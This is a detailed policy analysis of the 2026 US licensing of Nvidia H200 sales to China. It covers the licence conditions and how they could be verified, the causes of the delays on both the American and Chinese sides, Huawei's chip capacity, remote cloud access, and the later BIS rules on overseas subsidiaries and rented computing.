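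The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Trump Approved Nvidia's H200 China Chip Sales* (Sen, 2026). Meanwhile, Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, which also drew on the Financial Times.

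On 10 February, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a congressional hearing that his department had worked out the "very detailed" terms with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions, he deferred to Trump (Alper and Lawder, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). His answer was surprising because his department issues the licences, and several of the conditions depend on that trust.

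About two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it had a licence for a small number of H200s, subject to American inspection and the 25 percent duty (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026)). Nvidia and its customers had presumably accepted some version of the terms, but it is unclear who made concessions. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks read the licence in March and said it highlighted the risks of the sales, but disclosure rules barred them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

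At least one important term, a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, was not in the January rule. Quartz (2026) described the limit as part of the licensing terms.

### What could officials check after delivery?

The conditions on the chip and on total volumes are fairly easy to verify. Those on the customer's behaviour mostly rest on its word.

| Condition | Main evidence | Can US officials check it after delivery? |
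|---|---|---|
| Chip below the performance limits | Laboratory test | Settled before export |
| No delay to American orders | Exporter's order books | Largely, from records in the United States |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | Exporter's production plans | Partly, since it depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made |
| China's volume within the 50 percent cap | Exporter's shipment records | Yes |
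| Physical security | Description supplied through the exporter | Only by visiting the site |
| No military use | Assurances from the customer | Very little |
| No forbidden remote users | Customer's procedures and user list | Only with access to its records |
| No unauthorised transfer of model weights | Customer's promise | Only if it publishes them |

If Beijing allowed American officials to visit, they could confirm that the chips were in the right building. They would learn much less about what the chips were computing, or for whom. A cloud customer could be acting for someone else, and an employee could copy a model's weights without leaving any sign on the hardware.

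BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it chooses, and says it will do so routinely. But *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the rule does not explain how BIS can reliably check a Chinese customer's claims, or how it would punish false ones. The objection is strongest for the conditions on remote access. BIS can penalise Nvidia for a false certification much more easily than it can penalise a company in China, but Nvidia may have no way of knowing that its customer's claims were false.

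There was good reason to worry about false assurances. At a House hearing in January, Meeks cited a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China before the Justice Department broke it up in December (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). In March, after prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Lutnick that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome" (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026)). Smuggling cases don't show that licensed buyers would cheat. A large company such as Tencent would risk losing future supplies if it did, though a small, new company would have much less to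 lose.

BIS also kept some control over shipments after issuing a licence. Kessler testified in July that it had put buyers through a national security screening, which he did not describe, and had refused to authorise some purchase orders, according to a policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank critical of the sales. If BIS can refuse individual orders, it can cut off a customer it has come to distrust, although it cannot recover chips already delivered.

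## Who was holding up the sales by May 2026?

By mid-May 2026, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. The United States had licensed H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, and by most accounts they wanted the chips, but Beijing had not clearly agreed to let any into the country. Washington had caused much of the earlier delay. Nvidia reported no H200 licence until February, and one of Reuters' sources said a change on the American side had helped turn Beijing against the purchases.

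### January: close to a ban, then conditional approval

Beijing began to discourage purchases before the US rule existed. In early January, The Information reported that Chinese officials had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders, apparently as a step towards making them buy Chinese chips. Huang was much more optimistic that week at CES, a trade show in Las Vegas. He called Chinese demand "very high", said Nvidia had "fired up" its supply chain, and said that purchase orders would imply Beijing's approval, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026).

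By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock. BIS announced its new policy on 13 January 2026, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). But on the same day, Chinese officials summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. That week, customs authorities also told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter China. One person briefed on the instructions said they amounted to "basically a ban for now", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

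Officials did not give their reasons or say how long the measures would last, and Reuters could not establish whether they covered existing orders. Exemptions for universities and for research and development were under discussion. Beijing could therefore still approve some purchases and refuse others, as Washington had just done.

The Chinese government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent during Huang's visit to China in the last week of January, four people told Reuters. Other companies were waiting for later approvals, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. The AI developer DeepSeek then received a similar approval.

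The conditions attached to these approvals were unfinished. One source said the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, was responsible for writing them. Officials had previously discussed requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. A fifth source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing purchase orders under them.

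Huang told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had received no information about any approval and that he believed China was still finalising the licence, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*.

The figure of 400,000 is more than Washington was later reported to allow. At 75,000 chips each, the three companies could have bought 225,000. Even if Tencent's 150,000 were all H200s and ByteDance had one full allocation, the total would be only 300,000. So in late January, Beijing seems to have been willing in principle to admit a large number of H200s, as long as it could set the terms.

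### February: Washington settles its terms

Nvidia could not have shipped H200s without an American licence, whatever Beijing decided in January. In early February, the company and the US government were still arguing over the licence conditions.

The procedure can be slow even when everyone cooperates. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the department normally circulates a proposed licence and its conditions to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Once they agree, the applicant may see the conditions and suggest changes, which go back to the agencies for agreement. One source nevertheless expected at least some chips to reach China before Trump's meeting with Xi, then planned for April.

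Lutnick was talking about the American side of the delay when he insisted on 10 February that Nvidia "must live with" its licence terms, and in the reported remarks he did not blame Beijing. Alper and Lawder reported that, when asked about the decision to allow the sales, he deferred to Trump and mentioned China's "weaponization of critical minerals and rare earths" as another matter for the president. His answer suggests that the chips had become part of a wider trade negotiation, and that the department issuing the licences had limited control over it.

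Two weeks later, David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that, to his understanding, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers. Alper reported for Reuters that shipments were still stalled over "guardrails built into the process". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) later attributed the testimony to Lutnick, but Alper and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) name Peters.

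By the end of the month, Nvidia had its licence for "small amounts" of H200s. It disclosed this in its annual report, adding that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China". The US had approved sales to at least those few customers, and the uncertainty Nvidia described to its investors was about whether Beijing would let the chips in.

### March: Huang announces licences and orders

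On 17 March, Huang was much more confident, telling a press conference in San Jose, California, that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and purchase orders from "many" companies. Nvidia was also restarting production of the H200. According to the Financial Times, it had halted production because of the regulatory problems in both countries, and The Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary* says it had moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips.

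The same day, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Beijing had now also granted licences for many customers. Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had clearance from both governments. If this was correct, little remained before the first deliveries except American inspection and making or moving the chips.

The Chinese side was less certain. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington was "not aware of the specifics". According to LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales, source says*, a source at a Chinese company said that Nvidia had told the company it could place orders, but the source did not know whether the Chinese government had given final approval. It is odd that the company heard this from its American supplier, since in January the approvals had gone to the Chinese buyers. The company may not have been among those approved, but its uncertainty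 is a reason to be careful with the claim that Beijing had cleared the sales.

### April: Lutnick blames Beijing

At a Senate appropriations hearing on 22 April, three weeks before the Beijing summit, Lutnick told Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that he understood Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy the H200. But he said the central government "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips", because Beijing was trying to keep investment focused on its own industry.

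Lutnick had already told another Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* also reports his testimony that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. Coons was not satisfied and wrote to him in May to ask for exact figures (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

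Reuters quoted Lutnick's remark again in its 14 May story, alongside accounts of that week's events in Beijing, and said he had made it the month before. The remark is good evidence of how the commerce secretary saw the position in April, but it is not evidence about the summit.

Lutnick's explanation also left out any American part in the delay. Reuters reported from the hearing that disagreements over the terms "both in China and the US" had held up shipments (carried in The Standard as *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*).

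### May: the Reuters report and the Beijing summit

The Reuters report gave a more complicated explanation than Lutnick's. One source said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that changes on the American side had partly triggered Beijing's shift, though exactly what had changed was unclear. Another source said pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them strictly. This source linked the pressure to two recent regulations on supply chain security from the State Council, China's cabinet. The regulations had set off a search across the government for dependence on foreign technology.

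Reuters presented Lutnick's remark as echoing this last account, but the two differ slightly. Lutnick said Beijing had not let companies buy the chips. If officials there were still under pressure to block or vet the orders in mid-May, they may not yet have made a final decision.

The summit on 14 and 15 May looked like a chance to get one. The White House had initially left Huang out of its delegation. Some people in Washington thought it wanted to avoid a fight with Republicans who opposed Nvidia's access to China, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. On Tuesday 12 May, Trump changed his mind and called Huang, who boarded the presidential plane when it stopped to refuel in Alaska.

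Before the outcome of the talks was known, The Next Web expected Huang to ask Beijing to accept the H200s that Washington had already licensed, and to ease Chinese export restrictions on rare-earth magnets and gallium, a metal used in some chips. It expected the Chinese side to seek looser American controls on chipmaking equipment. In public, Huang spoke only in general terms, telling the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on the first day that he hoped Trump and Xi would use their good relationship to improve ties.

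Officials also said little about the chips. Lutnick's statements in April were still the most specific from the American side. He called relations with China a "delicate balance" and described a postponed rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of the balance of the full trade agreement. Chip controls were clearly something the two governments might bargain over, but he did not say that the H200 licences were on offer in exchange for anything.

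On 21 May, a week after the summit began, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had still not formally approved H200 imports. Nvidia had published its quarterly results the day before, with a forecast that assumed no revenue from data-centre chip sales to China. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

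Huang sounded resigned. He told CNBC that Chinese chipmakers were doing well "because we've evacuated that market", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). Two months earlier, he had told CNBC that both governments had cleared the sales.

### Did Huang and Lutnick contradict each other?

Before a Chinese company could use an H200, BIS had to license the sale, the customer had to order the chips, Beijing had to let them in, and Nvidia had to deliver them. Tom's Hardware described Huang's account in March and Lutnick's in April as conflicting, but the two are mostly compatible when one considers each step separately.

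| Stage | Huang, 17 March | Lutnick, 22 April | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence | Nvidia had licences for "many customers" | Blamed Beijing, not a lack of licences | BIS had issued 17 approvals to Nvidia by 11 May |
| Purchase order | "Many" companies had placed orders | Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy | Nvidia told one Chinese company it could order |
| Chinese permission | Both governments had cleared the sales | Beijing had not let companies buy | Nvidia was still uncertain on 20 May |
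| Delivery | Production was restarting | Nvidia had sold none | Nvidia had shipped none by 11 May |

Huang was talking mainly about licences and orders, and Lutnick about completed sales. A company can order chips expecting its government to approve the purchase, and the order stays on Nvidia's books even if no chips ship. So Nvidia could have had many orders in March and no completed sales in April.

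Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had Beijing's permission, but five weeks later Lutnick said that Chinese companies did not. Chinese officials may have changed their minds in between. In May, Reuters' source described a "shift" in China and said companies were pulling back, which would make more sense if officials had been more permissive before. Or the March approvals may have been conditional, like those in January, and Huang may have made them sound more final than they were.

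Nvidia's statements to investors favour Lutnick's version, at least for the spring. The company said in late February that it did not know whether China would allow imports, and Kress said almost the same on 20 May. Companies have to be careful in such statements because investors can sue over misleading ones. Huang had also been too optimistic in January, when he treated orders as a sign of Beijing's approval, about a week before customs authorities told agents not to let the chips in.

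Lutnick was defending an unpopular policy before hostile senators, and it helped him to say that China had received no chips and that Beijing was responsible. But Nvidia had no obvious reason to give the same explanation unless it was largely true. The company wanted to sell the chips and would have gained from telling investors that imports were about to begin.

### How strong is the case against Beijing?

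The best evidence is that BIS had issued Nvidia 17 approvals, covering more than half a million chips, and none had shipped. If American licences had been the only obstacle, some of these chips should have shipped by May, particularly those under the February licence. People in different positions also reported obstruction, including sources briefed on the customs instructions, an American cabinet secretary and Nvidia's finance chief.

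Beijing's resistance also started too early to be just a reaction to American licence terms. Officials were asking companies to pause orders in the first week of January, before BIS had published its conditions, and they had blocked purchases of the H20 the previous August. One of their reasons was to protect China's own chipmakers.

Beijing's position seems to have shifted between January and May. It restricted the H200 in mid-January, approved some purchases two weeks later, reportedly approved more in March, and then discouraged them again. Reuters raised the possibility in January that the government might be using the restrictions as a bargaining tactic in its talks with Washington. The shifts could fit that explanation, but they could also reflect a disagreement between officials who wanted to help Chinese chipmakers and others who wanted Chinese AI companies to have better chips.

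### How much of the delay was Washington's fault?

Washington was most responsible for the delay at the beginning. More than two months passed between Trump's announcement on 8 December and Nvidia's first reported licence, which covered only small amounts. Staff losses at BIS and Kessler's personal reviews probably lengthened the wait. During this period, the American process would have prevented deliveries even if Beijing had welcomed the chips.

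The backlog at BIS was a weaker explanation by May, because BIS had already issued licences. The conditions attached to those licences may still have delayed sales. A Chinese cloud company had to accept checks on its users. The chips also had to pass through the United States, largely so that Washington could collect its 25 percent share, and this detour made Beijing uneasy about possible tampering.

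The tariff also gave Nvidia a reason to wait for a clear answer from Beijing. If Nvidia had imported a large shipment into the United States before Beijing agreed to accept it, the company would have risked paying a non-refundable 25 percent tariff on chips that Chinese customs might then turn away.

Reuters' source did not specify what had changed on the American side. It may have been the licence terms that Washington settled in February, especially if they were stricter than Beijing had expected when it gave its conditional approvals in January. But without a date for the shift, it is impossible to say which American decisions came before it. The claim also rests on one anonymous person, who said only that the American change was part of the cause. It is a good reason not to put all the blame on Beijing, but it doesn't outweigh the evidence that Beijing was resisting the sales before any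 licence terms existed.

### Did the buyers lose interest?

Chinese companies held back at times. In late January they had Beijing's approval but were not placing orders. The Standard reported in early February that they were still waiting for clarity about the licences. In May, a source told Reuters that they had pulled back again.

Each time, though, they were responding to one government or the other. A company would have taken a considerable risk by ordering tens of thousands of chips without knowing whether it could import them. The Next Web repeated a report that Nvidia added to this risk by demanding full payment in advance. Nvidia denied this, saying it "would never ask customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to All About Industries' *Nvidia As A Pawn in the Chip Dispute H200 in China*.

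The companies still seem to have wanted H200s. They had ordered more than two million before the January restrictions, and Huang and Lutnick both said that Chinese customers wanted to buy, though they disagreed about Beijing's permission. The American checks or the prospect of having to buy Chinese chips as well may have put some companies off, but these were also conditions that governments had imposed or were considering.

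A chip shortage is not a convincing explanation either. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December, more than the 579,868 covered by all its approvals in May. It may have since sold some of that stock elsewhere, and it would have needed to make more to fill orders for two million chips, but it should have had enough for a first shipment.

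## Why would Beijing hold back chips that its companies wanted?

China's AI companies were short of computing power, and the H200 would have helped them immediately. The Chinese government wanted them to succeed, but it was also trying to build up a domestic chip industry that needed them as customers. Each H200 that Alibaba or Tencent installed in China might mean a smaller order for Huawei.

The best-supported explanation for Beijing's resistance is that it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. New security regulations and fear of tampering probably strengthened that resistance, and Beijing may also have hoped for concessions from Washington. Chinese officials did not answer Reuters' questions in May, so outsiders have had to infer most of this.

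Waiting also did fairly little harm in the spring of 2026, because Chinese companies could use more powerful Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Two American measures later in the year made it much harder for them to do so.

### Customers for Chinese chips

Reuters attributed Beijing's hesitation to a fear that imports would weaken the push to develop Chinese AI chips, and Lutnick gave the Senate much the same explanation in April. Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips before American controls tightened, Reuters reported on 14 May. Huang says Nvidia's share of AI accelerators there has since fallen to practically zero.

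Neither of these is an official Chinese source. The closest thing to direct evidence of Beijing's motive is a quota that officials discussed in January, under which companies would have to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. Such a quota is hard to explain except as a way to protect domestic sales.

A problem with this explanation is that China could not make enough AI chips to meet demand. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government was rationing capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, to put Huawei's orders first. Huawei could probably have sold everything it produced even if H200s had come in, so it did not need protection from imports, at least in the short term.

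Beijing probably held back the chips to strengthen China's own chip industry over several years. AI developers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled engineers. Companies have little reason to make that effort if they can get H200s, but without them they have to work with Huawei's chips, find the faults and help fix them. Investors are also more willing to fund new chip factories if they expect them to have customers.

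That reasoning is an inference, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, described a similar effect in November 2026. He predicted that American controls would "speed up" the development of China's chip industry, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Import restrictions from Beijing should also push companies towards Chinese chips.

### How good were Chinese chips, and how many could China make?

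When Trump opened H200 sales in December 2025, Huawei's leading AI chip was the Ascend 910C. Patel and colleagues had analysed it in April of that year, and by their figures it was not very far behind the H200:

| | Ascend 910C | H200 | 910C as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | 780 | 989 | 79% |
| Memory | 128 GB | 141 GB | 91% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 67% |
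| TPP | about 12,500 | about 15,800 | 79% |

These are theoretical peaks. How much of that speed a customer gets depends on the software, where Nvidia has a long lead.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of the 910Cs, and Bloomberg reported that White House officials thought it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), objected in a letter to Lutnick that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do it. Patel and colleagues wrote that CloudMatrix also draws about four times as much electricity, but they thought China had plenty of power and was short only of silicon.

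Huawei's bigger weakness was therefore quantity, and in 2025 it still depended on foreign factories to produce chips in volume. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical components of the 910C. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the Commerce Department cracked down. Each 910C combines two of these chips, so they would be enough for at most 1.5 million accelerators. Once they ran out, Huawei would have to rely on SMIC.

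The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei would need to finish its processors even if SMIC made more of them. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, which lets an accelerator read several terabytes a second. Two of the main producers are the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and the United States restricts sales of this memory to China. Moolenaar argued that these restrictions, together with those on chipmaking equipment, had kept SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT from producing the key components at scale.

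Forecasts of Huawei's output differed widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. But the White House was using estimates of "a few million" for the same chip and year, according to Bloomberg's account of the H200 decision in December.

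The highest figure would require either a very large stock of foreign parts or very fast improvement at SMIC. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or perhaps at all, without foreign suppliers. But he was campaigning against the sales, and his evidence that Huawei's next design, the 910D, was a step backward came from an investment news site.

Huawei planned to add 600,000 units of its leading chip in 2026, which would equal about 470,000 H200s in computing speed. By May, BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips for China. If those were all H200s, the licences could have brought in more computing power than Huawei's 600,000 chips would add. This helps explain why AI companies wanted the H200 so badly and why officials might have seen it as a threat to Huawei.

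Chinese suppliers besides Huawei included Alibaba. In September 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Two months later, Ganglani reported, Wu said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models, but that he did not expect production to increase greatly until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gave Wu a reason to praise the chips, so his caution about production volumes is more convincing than his confidence about performance.

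### Fear of tampering

Beijing was suspicious of Nvidia chips before the H200 policy. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

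The H200's detour through an American laboratory also worried Chinese officials, and Reuters reported unease in Beijing about "potential tampering or hidden vulnerabilities".

The fear had some basis. In November 2026, senators were still considering a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A government that depended on such chips might reasonably ask what else Washington could do with them. However, a laboratory testing a sample has little opportunity to alter tens of thousands of chips.

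The timing makes it harder to explain the delay by fear of tampering. Trump had announced the American inspections weeks before Beijing gave its conditional approvals in late January, so officials must have known about the risk by then and thought it manageable. Chinese companies were also training valuable models on Nvidia chips abroad, where Beijing had even less control over the hardware. Beijing may have worried more about chips inside China, since a remote shutdown there could disrupt services that people rely on. But the security argument was also convenient for anyone who wanted to help Huawei.

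### The supply chain regulations

The two State Council regulations that Reuters' source mentioned in May were probably Decrees 834 and 835, which Baker McKenzie's *China introduces new State Council decrees on supply chain security* describes together. Decree 834 covers supply chain security, and Decree 835 covers foreign laws that China believes unjustifiably regulate conduct outside the countries that passed them.

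Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 834 on 31 March 2026, and the government published it a week later. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026) gives its aims as preventing supply chain risks and protecting the economy and national security. The decree has 18 articles, and a translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* shows how it could affect chip purchases:

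- Under Article 7, government departments draw up a list of critical sectors. Integrated circuits are one of the fields the regulations target, according to Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security*.
- Under Article 9, they monitor whether supplies to those sectors are stable and issue warnings about risks.
- Article 10 calls for physical reserves, spare production capacity and more research.
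- Article 12 requires companies and research institutes to keep their core technologies and information systems "safe and controllable".
- Articles 14 and 15 let the government retaliate against foreign countries and companies that harm China's supply chains, for example by restricting trade with them.

An official reading these articles could easily conclude that a large new order of Nvidia chips was a bad idea. Washington had shown how unstable the supply could be by banning the H20 and then allowing it again within a few months.

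But the decree does not ban the H200 or mention Nvidia, and parts of it could support buying the chips. Article 4 encourages companies to diversify their suppliers, and a stock of H200s bought while Washington allowed it might count as one of the physical reserves in Article 10. So the regulations gave officials a reason to examine the orders but did not require a particular decision.

The American licence terms may have created a more specific conflict with Article 13, which lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules while collecting information about supply chains in China. Zhong Lun warns that this could apply to supply chain audits that foreign governments require. To get a licence, Nvidia had to collect details of its customers' security and cloud users and pass them to BIS. A cautious Chinese company might well have wanted official approval before providing them.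 Reuters' source did not mention this conflict, and it is unclear whether anyone in Beijing raised it.

The regulations also came too late to explain how the resistance began. Officials were already discouraging H200 purchases in January, nearly three months before Li signed the decree. The regulations better explain why pressure grew again in the spring, after Beijing had seemed willing to let some chips in.

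### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing may also have held back the H200 as a bargaining chip, most likely to get looser American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Next Web expected the Chinese side to bring up those controls at the May summit. Better equipment would help SMIC produce more chips, which would be more valuable to Beijing in the long run than a supply of H200s that Washington could cut off.

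No Chinese official is known to have offered such a trade, and refusing the H200 was a rather weak threat. It cost Nvidia sales and the US government its 25 percent share, but Reuters noted that the delay pleased China hawks in Washington, who did not want the chips sold to China.

Both governments treated chip controls as part of their wider relationship. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held off restricting exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reported. Chinese negotiators could reasonably expect to benefit from that kind of caution.

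China's clearest official statement concerns the American rule on rented computing in November. Its commerce ministry said the new restrictions went against agreements between Trump and Xi and put the global chip supply at risk. The ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for talks, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit within days, and the 2025 trade truce was due to end in January.

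The statement does not mention the H200, but it helps explain Beijing's priorities. Beijing had resisted imports of Nvidia chips, yet it objected strongly when its companies were about to lose access to them abroad. These positions are consistent if Beijing wanted its companies to have the computing power without giving Nvidia back the Chinese market. Its partial opening in the summer followed a similar pattern, as each company had to keep most of its licensed H200s outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

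### What could companies use instead?

Chinese chips seem to have been good enough for inference. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts in November 2026 that the company's cloud business mainly ran existing models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, Ganglani reported. Training was harder to move to Chinese chips. Lau said in the same call that Tencent's next Hunyuan model would take longer to train because of the new American restrictions, which suggests that Chinese chips were not an equal substitute.

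Some companies also had chips in reserve. ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026) reports that Tencent said in August 2025 it had enough accelerators to train its models for several years. But four months later, reports emerged that Datasection, a Japanese cloud company, would provide it with tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. In October 2026, news emerged that Tencent had rented another 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, though Oracle pulled out the following month. Either the reserve was smaller than Tencent had suggested or its needs had grown very quickly.

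Computing abroad was the most important alternative for training. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, send its instructions over the internet and bring home the finished model. American rules controlled where the chips went, and these chips never entered China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie thought Chinese companies probably also rented chips in the United States, but preferred other countries because Washington could collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

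Renting chips through the cloud had large advantages over buying H200s under licence. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud access had no per-customer limit and included Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. By total processing performance (TPP), about 33,000 rented Blackwell B200s would match the 75,000 H200s that BIS allowed each buyer.

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, Chan reported. A company that relied on it had to trust a foreign provider, and Washington could intervene. The company might also be unable to send sensitive data out of China. Still, these drawbacks were tolerable in May 2026, and remote access made it much easier for Beijing to refuse the H200 without badly damaging its own AI companies.

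### The guidance of 31 May: chips owned abroad

Chinese companies could also own chips abroad through foreign subsidiaries. This became easier in 2025, partly by accident. The November 2023 licence requirement also covered Chinese companies' purchases outside China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, which left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply buyers such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

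A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS said that they did. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the 2023 requirement still applied after the move, because the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only the rule's new provisions. A spokesperson called this a clarification of existing requirements, according to Quartz (2026).

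The clarification came rather late. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that Chinese subsidiaries may have been receiving Nvidia's best chips for almost a year, though the number was unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cited a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands.

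The guidance made it only moderately harder for Chinese companies to go without H200s. New purchases by their overseas subsidiaries clearly needed a licence, but legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". A Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign one. If it had planned to build its own data centre in Malaysia, the simplest response was to find a Malaysian or Japanese company that would own the chips and rent them out.

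### The rule of 16 November: chips rented abroad

On 16 November 2026, BIS also acted against renting, with a new rule that it said should stop Chinese companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in other countries to get around the limits on chip exports. Unusually, BIS (2026) noted that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It took effect on 19 November.

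Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. In chips, that is:

H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

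B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330

This is tiny by industry standards. A single buyer's limit of 75,000 H200s is about a hundred times as large. Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore have a strong reason to comply, although the rule does not switch off the chips they already have. BIS also required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies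 headquartered in the United States can avoid this second requirement if they file monthly reports, and that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The exemption for recommendation systems could matter a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, though it would not help them train a new language model.

The rule immediately affected Chinese companies' plans. Lau said that it "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when a company had begun renting or building abroad. Wu told investors that the rule would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027. He suggested that growth in its cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before recovering to at least 50 percent by 2028, about when he expected T-Head to be producing many more chips.

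The rule removed much of what had made it practical for Beijing to turn down the H200 in the spring. But officials could no longer make up the loss by allowing more H200 imports, because Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the chips.

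## How much money was at stake?

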